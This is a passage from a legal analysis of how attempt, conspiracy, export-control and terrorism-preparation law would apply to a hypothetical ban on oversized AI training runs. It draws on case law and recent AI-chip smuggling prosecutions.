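| Connecting the chips on site | Possible, with a stronger case than at purchase | No | Almost certainly not |
| Preparing data and code | Probable once a run of illegal size is ready on a working cluster | Probably not | Probably not |
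| Starting the run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passing 10^25 operations | Completed crime | Completed crime | Completed crime |

A customer who rents chips skips the purchase and installation, so the American and English tests give closer results than for a buyer. The earliest act that could plausibly count as a substantial step is reserving enough chips for an illegal run and uploading the code, and the customer could start the run an hour later.

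### A run in progress

With 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization, the secret planner's run would take about 87 days and pass the limit of 10^25 operations after about 29 days. The firm would be guilty only of an attempt until that point and of the completed offense afterward, even though two thirds of the training would remain.

*Gregg v. United States* (1940), another case the Fifth Circuit discussed in *Mandujano*, is a close parallel. Gregg was charged over liquor he had tried to bring into Kansas illegally. The court held that transporting goods into a state is a continuing act, and that his attempt began when he loaded his car and set off, long before he reached the state line. A training run is also a continuing act, and it crosses a legal threshold at its end.

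Intent remains essential throughout. Suppose two identical clusters have each done 5 × 10^24 operations. One operator intends to stop at 9 × 10^24, just below the limit, and the other intends to go on to 3 × 10^25. Only the second is committing an attempt, and an inspector who measured power use or counted operations could not tell the two apart.

Under the English test, the police could probably arrest the directors for an attempt only in the period between the launch and the limit, which would be about three days with 100,000 chips.

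### Purpose, knowledge and suspicion

Without the directors' signed plan, intent would be the main issue at trial. A person acts with purpose if they want to bring something about, and with knowledge if they are aware that it will happen, whether or not they want it. The difference matters for people who take part in a forbidden run without particularly wanting to break the limit.

English law would allow a research director to be convicted even if they cared only about the quality of the model and regarded the number of operations as a nuisance. A jury may find intent if the accused foresaw a result as virtually certain, and the Law Commission supports that rule for attempts. Its example is someone who plants a bomb on a plane for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die. If the bomb doesn't explode, the bomber is guilty of attempted murder. Similarly, a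 research director who approved a run of 3 × 10^25 operations knew that it would pass the limit of 10^25. An American prosecutor would reach the same result by arguing that anyone who sets out to complete a run of that size has the purpose of passing the limit.

An engineer who thinks a run might pass the limit if the team keeps extending it may be reckless, but does not yet intend to exceed the limit.

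The supplier is even less likely to be liable. The Model Penal Code covers conduct "designed to aid another" to commit a crime, but the supplier's sale is designed to earn money, and its manager only suspects what the chips are for. The English Act excludes attempts to aid or abet a crime. A separate English statute covers people who assist a crime, but someone who does not deliberately encourage the crime is liable only if they believe it will happen, so the manager's suspicion is not enough.

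### The firm that waits

The waiting firm has written that it will carry out a forbidden run if its rivals violate the ban. The leading American case on such conditional plans is *Holloway v. United States* (1999), which concerned a federal carjacking statute that required an intent to kill or seriously injure. François Holloway and an armed accomplice had taken cars at gunpoint. The accomplice testified that they had not planned to hurt anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a hard time. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that an intent to harm the driver if necessary was enough. In dissent, Justice Scalia argued that nobody uses "intent" that way in ordinary English.

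The majority drew on another rule in the Model Penal Code, under which a conditional purpose counts unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. That exception covers a firm that is waiting only for repeal. It doesn't cover a firm that is waiting for a rival to violate the law, because the second forbidden run would be as dangerous as the first, and possibly more so if the two firms were racing.

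English law is similar. The Law Commission quotes a judge's example of conspirators who agree to rob a bank tomorrow if the coast is clear. They intend to rob it, despite the condition. The Commission adds that someone who plans to cross that bridge "if and when I come to it" has no conditional intent, because they have not yet decided.

The same distinction explains an early American case that seems to contradict *Holloway*. In *United States v. John D. Quincy* (1832), the defendant had helped fit out a ship in Baltimore that later attacked foreign vessels. The owner's plan to use it as a privateer, a private warship, depended on raising money in the West Indies. The Supreme Court required a "fixed intention" that was "not conditional or contingent". A jury could convict if the plan was fixed when the ship left Baltimore, even though a lack of money might have defeated it later. But a wish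 to go privateering that would become a plan only if the owner raised the money was not a crime.

The waiting firm's minutes record a decision ("we will train if"), so under *Holloway* the firm probably has the necessary intent. Minutes that said "we will review our position if" would probably not show intent, and company lawyers would recommend that wording after the first prosecution. A jury could still find intent despite the wording, but it would need other evidence, such as a budget for the larger run or instructions to engineers to keep it ready.

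Even with the incriminating minutes, an attempt charge should fail while the firm is still waiting. The firm uses its chips for smaller lawful runs, so they serve a lawful purpose of the actor, and its conduct doesn't strongly corroborate a plan to break the law. If a rival violated the ban and the firm then prepared a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, the firm would be in the same position as the secret planner. Conditional intent matters more for offenses that require less conduct, such as agreeing to commit a crime or acquiring something with a criminal purpose.

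### What could prove purpose

Lawyers in the *Quincy* case argued about the ship's fittings and cargo. According to the Supreme Court report, the ship had larger sails and masts than a merchant vessel needed, a port for a gun, a box of muskets and thirteen kegs of gunpowder. The government's lawyer also pointed out that the ship could carry several hundred barrels but had left without any cargo to sell.

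Prosecutors could examine a cluster in the same way. If the secret planner were really building a customer-support chatbot, it would have customers, or at least salespeople and software for answering queries. Their absence would not prove that the firm planned a forbidden run, but it would have trouble explaining why it needed 10,000 chips.

The configuration file is likely to be the best piece of evidence. By the usual rule of thumb, a file that specified 250 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens would describe a run of 3 × 10^25 operations. Prosecutors would want to know whether the firm had any use for the file besides estimating costs. A reservation of all 10,000 chips for three months would support the inference that the firm meant to carry out the run. So would a timetable with a launch date, or a series of small test runs that the engineers used to choose settings for a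 model of that size.

Concealment is harder to interpret because companies often buy chips through subsidiaries or keep a site secret to hide their plans from rivals. Lying to a regulator is more suspicious than withholding information from competitors. Hiding the size of the run is more suspicious still, for example by giving one continuous run several names so that each part appears to be below the limit. The firm would have little commercial reason to do that.

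A court can also test an innocent explanation against the details. Stone, the man with the bomb, claimed that his attack was performance art and that letters he had sent to journalists were part of the drama. The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland noted that the letters would not have arrived until the next morning, and that by then they would have been plainly untrue if he had meant no harm. Stone also claimed to have disabled his fuses, but an expert had found that they would light.

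The cloud company and the university could still attract suspicion. A customer might reserve most of the cloud company's chips for months, and a professor might keep a file describing an illegal run to study what it would cost. Neither institution intends to commit the target offense, so neither is guilty of an attempt, however many chips it owns. But someone could misread their records, and that risk is greatest in American courts, where the same document can prove both the intent and the lack of any lawful purpose for the chips.

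### Impossible attempts

Suppose that, unknown to the secret planner, its chips are counterfeit or a design flaw will crash every run at 8 × 10^24 operations. The firm could not complete the offense, but this would be no defense in American or English law. Under the Model Penal Code, courts judge the conduct by the circumstances as the accused "believes them to be", and the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* has a similar rule. In a New York case that the Fifth Circuit discussed in *Mandujano*, the defendants were guilty of attempting to possess heroin even though federal agents had secretly replaced it with soap powder.

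The same principle applies if an undercover agent offers to sell chips that don't exist, so the directors can't defend themselves by pointing out that the agent would never have delivered. But the rule on impossibility removes only that defense, and the prosecution must still show that the firm had gone far enough toward the crime to have attempted it. An American court might treat the payment as a substantial step, by analogy with Mandujano's $650. An English court would probably find that the directors had only tried to obtain materials, which is preparation whether or not the seller is genuine. In the United States, the directors could also plead entrapment if the agent had talked them into a crime they weren't already inclined to commit.

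*Oviedo* shows that an impossible attempt can also be hard to prove. Oviedo sold an undercover agent a substance he said was heroin, but it was actually a legal chemical. He might have believed it was heroin or been cheating a customer. The court overturned his conviction because his acts fitted both explanations. A seller who promised "enough chips for an illegal run" and delivered worthless ones would raise a similar doubt.

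Someone who mistakenly believes that the legal limit is 10^24, and secretly carries out a run of 5 × 10^24, is not guilty, because the crime they attempted is imaginary. But a person who hopes to pass the real limit with 16 H100s intends a real crime, even though it would take about 50 years. The Code allows a judge to reduce the charge for such hopeless efforts or, in extreme cases, dismiss it.

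### Changing one's mind

A training run can last for weeks, so the people behind it have time to reconsider. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who abandons an attempt has a defense if the renunciation is voluntary and complete. It isn't voluntary if the person stops because of a newly discovered risk of getting caught or an unexpected difficulty, and it isn't complete if the person is only waiting for a better moment. The robbers in *Jackson* could not base this defense on leaving the bank on the first Monday, because they had only postponed the robbery.

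Suppose that the secret planner stops its run at 6 × 10^24 operations. The directors have a good defense under the Code if they stopped because they had come to believe that the model would be dangerous, but not if they stopped because an inspector had asked for the building's electricity records. Engineers can resume a run from a saved file, so keeping the half-trained model would suggest a postponement, while deleting it would support a claim of complete renunciation. Once the run passed 10^25 operations, the offense would be complete and renunciation would no longer be a defense.

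Legal systems differ on whether voluntarily abandoning an attempt is a defense. Section 24 of the German Criminal Code exempts a person who does so. English law has no such defense once conduct is more than merely preparatory, and several federal appeals courts in the United States have refused to recognize one. Its absence matters less in England, where an attempt starts so late that someone who has bought and connected the chips can still stop without having committed one. An American defendant could become liable much earlier, so a federal ban on attempts would need an express renunciation clause more.

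### How attempts are punished

The federal drug law in *Mandujano* sets the same maximum penalty for an attempt as for the completed crime, and the English Act generally does too. The Model Penal Code grades the two equally, except that it grades an attempt to commit the most serious class of felony one level lower. California generally halves the sentence for an attempt, and German judges may reduce the sentence.

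Equal maximum sentences for attempts and completed crimes are easy to defend when only the police prevented the crime. A firm whose training run they stop at 9 × 10^24 operations is as much to blame as one whose run they stop a few days later, after it has passed the limit. The case is weaker for the earliest conduct that counts as an attempt under the American test, because a firm with a connected cluster and a prepared run has trained nothing and may still decide not to go ahead. A judge can give a shorter sentence for this reason, but a firm that is deciding whether to stop can't count on it. Where the law also has no defense of renunciation, the directors' only legal reason to shut down a run before it reaches the limit is the hope of a lenient judge.

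## Conspiracy, and how it is already charged over AI chips

In a conspiracy, the agreement itself is the offense, so prosecutors don't have to show how close the conspirators came to carrying it out. An English court could therefore convict the secret planner's directors of conspiracy for a decision they made before ordering any chips, though it might acquit them of an attempt even after they had bought, housed and connected 10,000.

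American prosecutors already bring conspiracy charges against people accused of smuggling AI chips to China. Those cases are the best available guide to how the charge would work against people who secretly stockpile chips, although the underlying crime is an unlicensed export rather than a training run.

### When an agreement becomes a crime

The general American conspiracy statute, 18 U.S.C. 371, applies when two or more people conspire to commit any federal offense and at least one of them does "any act to effect the object of the conspiracy". The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or less if the planned offense is a misdemeanor.

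This overt act can be much smaller than the substantial step that an attempt requires, and it can be lawful. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), the government prosecuted Communist Party leaders and relied on two orderly public meetings as overt acts. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions for other reasons, but it accepted that an overt act need not be criminal and only has to show that the conspiracy is at work. Asking a supplier for a price on 10,000 chips would be enough. If the secret planner's directors agreed on the forbidden run on a Monday and one of them sent that request on Tuesday, all of them would be guilty of conspiracy that day. Prosecutors might have to wait months, until the directors had a working cluster, before they could safely charge an attempt.

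English law doesn't require even the request. Under section 1 of the Criminal Law Act 1977, people commit conspiracy by agreeing on a course of conduct that will "necessarily amount to or involve" an offense if carried out as they intend. The directors would be guilty on Monday, and the maximum sentence would generally be the same as for the run itself.

The word "necessarily" excludes some agreements. In *R v Reed* (1982), the Court of Appeal gave the example of two people who agree to drive from London to Edinburgh in a time that they can achieve legally only if traffic is exceptionally light. They have not conspired to speed, because they could carry out their plan without speeding. Two founders who agree to build the best model their budget allows are in a similar position if they might manage it with fewer than 10^25 operations. If they instead agree on a run of 3 × 10^25 operations,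 they cannot carry out their plan without exceeding 10^25.

Some American conspiracy statutes don't require an overt act either. In *United States v. Shabani* (1994), the Supreme Court held unanimously that prosecutors did not have to prove one under the federal drug conspiracy statute, because the common law had never required it and Congress had not added the requirement. *Whitfield v. United States* (2005) applied the same reasoning to money laundering conspiracies. If Congress added only the words "or conspires" to a ban on training runs, the crime would be complete as soon as the parties agreed. In practice this would change little, since there is little evidence of an agreement until somebody acts on it.

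The agreement can be informal or unspoken, and prosecutors usually prove it from messages and conduct. The members need not all know one another, but each must know and share the essential aim. A technician who installs network cables for what she believes is a chatbot company has not agreed to a forbidden training run.

A conspiracy can continue after its goal has become impossible. In *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003), police stopped a truck in Nevada and seized the illegal drugs it was carrying. With the drivers' help, they took the truck to a shopping mall in Idaho, where two men came to collect it. The Supreme Court rejected the Ninth Circuit's rule that the seizure ended the conspiracy and that anyone who joined later was therefore not guilty. It treated a criminal agreement as a danger in itself, partly because people who act together are more likely to succeed and less likely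 to give up. If federal agents intercepted the secret planner's chips and let a truckload of disabled ones continue to the building, an engineer who then joined the plan would still be guilty of conspiracy.

Conspiracy law is much harsher than the law of attempt on the waiting firm, because the directors could be guilty over a contingency plan they never use. The offense requires little or no conduct beyond their conditional decision. In England, they may have committed it by approving the minutes. Under section 371, prosecutors would also need an act to carry out the plan. They might point to the purchase of the chips, but the directors would reply that the chips were for lawful runs. An instruction to the engineers to keep a larger run ready would be harder to explain.

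### Lone buyers and colleagues

A person who plans alone can't commit conspiracy. Few people could spend $340 million on chips without help, but helpers are conspirators only if they know of the plan and join it. A rich founder could tell the engineers that the government had authorized the run, or divide the work so that none of them knew its total size.

A founder could also use AI agents to write the code, order equipment and supervise the run. That would not be a conspiracy, because both the American and the English statutes require another person. As agents take over more of this work, a lone offender becomes more plausible, and the police would have to rely on the law of attempt or a separate preparatory offense.

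A person acting alone can't meet the requirement for a second conspirator by setting up a company. In *R v McDonnell* (1966), an English court held that a man could not conspire with companies when he was their only responsible director. A US federal appeals court reached a similar result for a sole owner in *United States v. Stevens* (1990).

Two directors of the same company are separate people, however, so they can conspire with each other. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire under the main American antitrust statute, because they act as one business. Defense lawyers have tried to extend this exception to ordinary criminal conspiracies, but federal appeals courts have refused, so the secret planner's directors could not argue that they were only a single firm making a decision.

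Federal courts find no conspiracy when the only other party is an undercover agent, because the agent never really agreed to commit the crime. Under the Model Penal Code, a defendant who believed the agreement was real is still guilty of conspiracy.

### Sellers and landlords

A supplier can help a conspiracy without belonging to it. The two leading American cases, about sales of sugar and morphine, show fairly well where the boundary lies.

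In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with the operators of illegal stills. Some of the sellers may well have known what their customers were making, but the Supreme Court held that this did not make them conspirators, because the evidence didn't show that they knew of an agreement among the distillers. Judge Learned Hand had gone further in the appeals court, writing that a seller must in some sense promote the venture and "have a stake in its outcome".

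In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), by contrast, the Supreme Court upheld a supplier's conspiracy conviction. A mail-order drug company had sold morphine for years to a doctor in a small South Carolina town. Toward the end, it was sending him 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, enough for about 400 doses a day. The federal narcotics bureau had warned the company that doctors who broke the law were using it as a source, and that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The company kept offering discounts on bulk orders. The Court held that it had gone beyond indifference and actively cooperated in a business from which it profited.

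The Court also distinguished morphine, which federal law restricted, from sugar, which anybody could buy. A seller of morphine therefore had more reason to notice an abnormal order. AI chips sold inside the United States are currently closer to sugar. A licensing system for large purchases would bring them closer to morphine, because sellers would then know what a lawful buyer had to show them.

The test supplier is probably not a conspirator under either decision. Its manager only suspects a crime, and the supplier makes a single sale at the usual profit. Most training runs are lawful, and a buyer who lies about wanting to train a model may be hiding a product from competitors.

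The result could change if a regulator had warned the supplier about this customer, or if the supplier had split its invoices to keep the order out of an official register. It could also change if the contract paid the supplier a bonus when the finished model passed a certain size, because the supplier would then have a stake in the outcome.

The manager's failure to ask questions might count as knowledge. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case whose test federal courts also use in criminal trials, people are willfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Even if this established knowledge, the prosecution would still have to show that the manager had joined the plan.

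English conspiracy law also protects a supplier who only suspects a crime. In *R v Saik* (2006), a man who ran a currency exchange in London admitted suspecting that the cash he changed came from crime. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed his conviction for conspiracy to launder money. Reasonable grounds for suspicion were enough for the laundering offense itself, but conspiracy required him to intend or know that the money came from crime.

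A landlord has longer to learn what a tenant is doing, because a lease continues after it is signed. *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeal, concerned a telephone answering service whose owner knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court held that knowledge alone did not make him part of a conspiracy to commit prostitution. It suggested that a jury could infer intent to further the crime if a supplier charged inflated prices, sold something with no lawful use, or did far more business with the customer than lawful demand could explain. It left open whether knowledge could be enough for some serious felonies.

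The secret planner has lied to its landlord, so the landlord is innocent when the lease begins. Suppose a maintenance worker later sees the planned size of the run on a screen and tells the landlord. Under *Lauria*, continuing to collect the normal rent is probably not conspiracy, unless a court considers the forbidden run serious enough for knowledge alone to suffice. A landlord who triples the rent in return for silence, or signs a false lease to mislead an inspector, has probably joined the plan.

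### Answering for the others, and leaving

In the federal courts, a conspirator can also be guilty of crimes that a co-conspirator commits. *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946) concerned two brothers who evaded the tax on whiskey. Walter Pinkerton committed the individual tax offenses. His brother Daniel was in prison for part of the time, and there was no evidence that he took a direct part in them. The Supreme Court still upheld Daniel's convictions, because the offenses furthered the brothers' agreement and he could reasonably have foreseen them.

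Under the *Pinkerton* rule, a director of the secret planner who voted for the run and then did nothing would be guilty of the target offense when the run passed 10^25 operations. If a colleague lied to a federal inspector while the plan was under way, the director could be guilty of that too. The Model Penal Code rejects this rule, and English law has no equivalent. An English court would have to find that the director intentionally assisted or encouraged the particular crime. Voting for the run would normally count as encouraging others to carry it out, but not necessarily as encouraging them to lie about it.

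A conspirator can limit their liability by withdrawing. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Smith v. United States* (2013) that the defendant has to prove the withdrawal, and that ceasing to take part is not enough without some act that breaks with the plan, such as telling the other members or the police. Withdrawal ends responsibility for what the others do later, but the person remains guilty of the conspiracy they already joined. The Model Penal Code offers a full defense only to someone who voluntarily prevents the conspiracy from succeeding. In England, the offense is complete once the parties have agreed.

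These rules give an insider a weak incentive to come forward. An engineer who joined the plan in January and reports it in March avoids a conviction for the completed run, but can still be convicted of conspiracy unless the prosecutor is lenient. Prosecutors often are, because insiders are best able to prove an agreement.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that makes AI servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The company is not a defendant.

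According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company order servers in its name. A shipping firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the necessary license. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Over a few weeks in April and May 2025, at least $510 million worth went to China.

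Prosecutors announced three counts, all for conspiracy. Conspiracy to violate export controls carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, while conspiracy to smuggle goods and conspiracy to defraud the United States carry a maximum of five years each. Prosecutors charged conspiracy even though they allege that large numbers of servers reached China. One likely reason is that a conspiracy charge lets them present the orders, shipments and concealment as parts of a single agreement, without proving which defendant was responsible for each shipment.

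Otherwise lawful acts can be overt acts in a conspiracy, and much of the alleged concealment consisted of such acts. The Southeast Asian company allegedly rented warehouses, which the defendants filled with thousands of non-working replicas to make inspectors believe the real servers were still there. Before a visit by the Department of Commerce, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

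According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment also alleges that Chang helped produce false leases that suggested the buyer had enough data-center space for everything it was ordering. A landlord who knowingly signed such a lease would be helping to hide the scheme and could be a conspirator, unlike one who had simply rented out a warehouse.

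Liaw and Chang worked for the same manufacturer, and prosecutors say the two deceived its compliance staff. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a board-led investigation found no evidence that the company's current senior managers knew of the scheme. If both accounts are right, a conspiracy existed inside the firm without its leaders taking part. The same could happen at an AI company if two executives planned a forbidden run and hid it from the board.

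Since *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), the charge of defrauding the United States under section 371 has covered agreements to obstruct the government's lawful work by dishonest means, even if the government loses no money. Two executives who agreed to deceive a federal inspector about their chips could therefore commit this offense even if no law limited training runs. Lying only to a landlord, as the secret planner has done so far, is not enough to support the charge.

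Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, lists four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the charges announced in March. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, but any terms on cooperation remain undisclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The court plans to sentence Sun on September 8, 2027.

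Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial was due to begin in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to the defense. Chang had not appeared in court by October, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Sun's plea establishes only his own guilt, so prosecutors still have to prove that Liaw and Chang joined the agreement.

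### A $300 million case and two failed orders

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through other countries to send servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). He faces one count of conspiring to violate export controls, one of smuggling and one of conspiring to launder money, according to Kovar (2026) in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. The case therefore combines conspiracy charges with a charge for a completed crime, smuggling.

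In one of the alleged transactions, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. At that price, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would have bought about 9,000 servers, or roughly 70,000 chips if each server held eight. That is seven times as many as any test buyer ordered.

In the case most relevant to early intervention, the orders failed. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a plan that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly began in May 2023. In October, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a company in Thailand and signed a certificate stating that they were not destined for China. Six hundred of the servers contained restricted chips, about 4,800 in total at eight per server. In January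 2024, he paid more than $20 million toward the order.

The seller then grew suspicious. When English asked it to copy Zheng and Kelly on an email discussion, the seller pointed out that Zheng's company was in China, and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chip manufacturer tried and failed to verify the customer in Thailand. Neither this order nor a second one, for 500 servers in April 2024, went through. The test supplier noticed similar warning signs but shipped anyway.

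Prosecutors charged all three men with conspiracy in March 2026 even though the deals had collapsed. Their evidence includes group messages about fake company details, the price of chips in China and the need to avoid mentioning China to potential partners. When Kelly noted that he had told other people similar things, Zheng allegedly replied, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence". That is mostly wrong in a conspiracy case, where talk is often the best evidence of an agreement.

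An NVIDIA spokesperson told The Daily Signal that the would-be smugglers had failed the company's checks and received no chips from it. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but prosecutors also say the checks delayed the first order. The arrests came almost two years after the second order. Conspiracy law allowed prosecutors to act before any chip had left the country, but only if they knew about the plan at the time.

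In 2025, prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to export NVIDIA chips to China, according to the Department of Justice. In another case that year, the department accused two people in California of carrying out such exports from October 2022 to July 2025.

### Buying or storing chips for someone else's violation

American export law also has an offense closer to a ban on preparation. Its main criminal provision, 50 U.S.C. 4819, makes it unlawful to violate the export rules, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause a violation. A person who does any of this willfully faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The provision doesn't mention an overt act, so under the reasoning of *Shabani*, prosecutors probably don't have to prove one.

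The same statute and a regulation, 15 CFR 764.2(e), also forbid ordering, buying, storing, selling, transporting or financing a controlled item with knowledge that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with it. The rule does not require an agreement, so it can apply to someone who acts alone, and the person does not have to come close to an illegal export. A warehouse owner violates the rule by continuing to store a tenant's servers after learning that the tenant intends to ship them to China without a license.

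This goes well beyond *Falcone*, because a supplier doesn't need to promote the scheme or have a stake in it. The regulations also define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. An official can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning others. A manager who notices clear warning signs of an illegal export and deliberately asks no questions could therefore be liable.

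The criminal offense also requires willfulness, meaning knowledge that the conduct is unlawful, so a careless warehouse owner is unlikely to go to prison. Without proving willfulness, the government can still impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. For a supplier that had sold $340 million worth of chips, the maximum would be $680 million.

None of these provisions would stop the secret planner, because it exports nothing. The supplier and the landlord are also safe, because the provisions apply to them only if the violation they learn about is a violation of export law.

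Until recently, a Chinese company could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in a data center in another country. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The test cloud company might need a license for some of its customers.

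The new rule covers who uses the chips as well as where they are, which brings it a step closer to controlling training. But a license requirement based on the customer's nationality doesn't depend on the size of the planned training run. It could apply to a Chinese company renting chips for a customer-support chatbot, but would not apply to an American company renting the same chips for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations.

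In May 2025, the Commerce Department came closer to regulating the purpose of a training run. It warned exporters that they might need a license if they knew a data center would use their chips to train models for Chinese parties, and that those models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The prohibited act is still supplying the chips or supporting the training without a license, and the warning does not cover large civilian runs.

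Smuggling cases also offer evidence that a prosecutor of the secret planner wouldn't have. English had to sign a statement about where the servers were going, and Lui allegedly submitted documents that named permissible buyers and destinations. Investigators can compare these documents with where the servers end up. A domestic buyer doesn't have to tell the government what its chips are for, and the secret planner's chips would stay in the same building whether the planner used them to train a forbidden model or to serve a chatbot.

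## Terrorism law: crimes of preparation and possession

Britain, Australia and Germany have made it an offense to prepare for terrorism and, in some cases, merely to possess something useful for it. Someone who plans an attack alone can therefore be guilty of a serious crime long before the plan amounts to an attempt. Courts have had to decide when a sack of fertilizer, a map or a computer file is part of a terrorist plan. Under a law against acquiring chips for a forbidden training run, they would similarly have to decide when chips are part of a plan for such a run.

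The official notes to Britain's *Terrorism Act 2006* (2006) explain why Parliament thought attempt and conspiracy were not enough. Neither covered preparation by a person acting alone. Both also required a specific offense, so they did not cover someone who meant to commit an act of terrorism but hadn't yet chosen which one.

### Any preparation, with intent

Section 5 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* applies to anyone who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, and engages in "any conduct in preparation" for doing so. The conduct can be lawful in itself. The section has no special defense, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. According to Lowe's *Preparation of Terrorist Acts, Section 5 Terrorism Act 2006*, it allows investigators to consider an arrest while a suspect is still preparing.

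If a legislature copied section 5 but replaced terrorism with the target offense, the secret planner's directors would be guilty as soon as one of them asked a supplier for a price, and so would a founder who worked alone. The cloud company and the university would commit no offense, however many chips they bought, because they don't intend a forbidden run. The supplier would not be guilty either, because it suspects that its customer will commit a crime but doesn't intend to help.

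Proof would be harder because section 5, unlike the American test for attempt, doesn't require conduct that corroborates the criminal purpose. When the conduct is ordinary, the trial is almost entirely about what the accused intended. Without the directors' signed plan, the prosecutor might have only a price request that any honest buyer could have sent.

### Possession in suspicious circumstances

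Section 57 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* requires less proof of intent. It criminalizes possessing an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that the possession is for a purpose connected with terrorism. The accused has a defense if the purpose was innocent. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

The section's wording places a reverse burden on the accused, who must "prove" the innocent purpose, but section 118 of the same Act makes that burden much lighter. The accused only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the defense beyond reasonable doubt. Under a similar law on chips, the cloud company could produce its customer contracts, and the prosecutor would have to show that they were a front. If the accused offers no innocent explanation, however, a jury can convict on reasonable suspicion.

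The phrase "connected with" could have made section 57 extremely broad. New Law Journal's *R v Zafar and others, R v K* (2008) describes the case in which the Court of Appeal narrowed the section. The defendants had extremist literature on computer discs and drives. Prosecutors alleged that they planned to train in Pakistan and then fight in Afghanistan, and argued that the material only needed to have a purpose connected with the journey.

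The court disagreed and quashed the convictions. It required a direct connection between the article and an act of terrorism, so the circumstances had to suggest that the defendants intended to use the literature for terrorism, for example to incite one another to fight. The trial judge had not made this clear to the jury. The court contrasted the literature with an ingredient that someone intends to put in a bomb, where the connection is obvious.

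Chips that someone intends to use for a forbidden run are like the bomb ingredient, because they would be used in the crime itself. The court's reading also covers articles intended for use in preparation, so a few chips on which engineers tested settings for the run could count, but a laptop with essays arguing against AI regulation would not.

Later that year, in *R v Altimimi* (2008), the Court of Appeal applied the narrower test to a man whose computers held instructions for making explosives, a detonator and a nail bomb. He denied that the files were his. The prosecution called him a "sleeper" who kept the material ready for use when he or others thought it appropriate. The court upheld his convictions and his nine-year sentence, when the maximum for each offense was ten years.

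The idea of a terrorist sleeper could be used against a firm that stockpiles chips and waits. A possession offense doesn't require any progress toward the crime, so a prosecutor could argue that the firm keeps its chips both for lawful runs and for an unlawful one if its rivals break the law. A statute would have to specify whether that second, conditional purpose is enough for a conviction.

Section 57 also makes possession easier to prove. If an article was on premises that the accused occupied or habitually used, the court may assume that the accused possessed it unless they show that they did not know about it or had no control over it. In a data center that houses equipment for dozens of customers, this rule would expose the operator to suspicion over the customers' chips.

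### Useful information and reasonable excuses

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offense to collect or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist, or to view it online. The maximum sentence is again 15 years. The Court of Appeal noted in *Rowe v Regina* (2007) that section 58, unlike section 57, does not include a specific intention.

In *Regina v G; Regina v J* (2009), the House of Lords confirmed that prosecutors did not have to prove that either defendant had collected the material for terrorism. They had to show that he had it, knew that he had it and knew what kind of information it contained. G, a prisoner with paranoid schizophrenia, had drawn up plans to bomb a local army center and said he did it to upset the prison officers. J (Pa Monde Jobe) had a large library that included an al-Qaeda training manual.

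A person charged under section 58 can escape conviction by showing a "reasonable excuse". In *K v Regina*, the Court of Appeal held that any purpose other than assisting terrorism was enough, even a criminal one. The House of Lords rejected that reading a year later. It gave the example, reproduced in the European Court of Human Rights' *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011), of a burglar who held details of the Home Secretary's security system because he planned to steal her jewelry. Under the Court of Appeal's reading, the planned burglary would have been a reasonable excuse.

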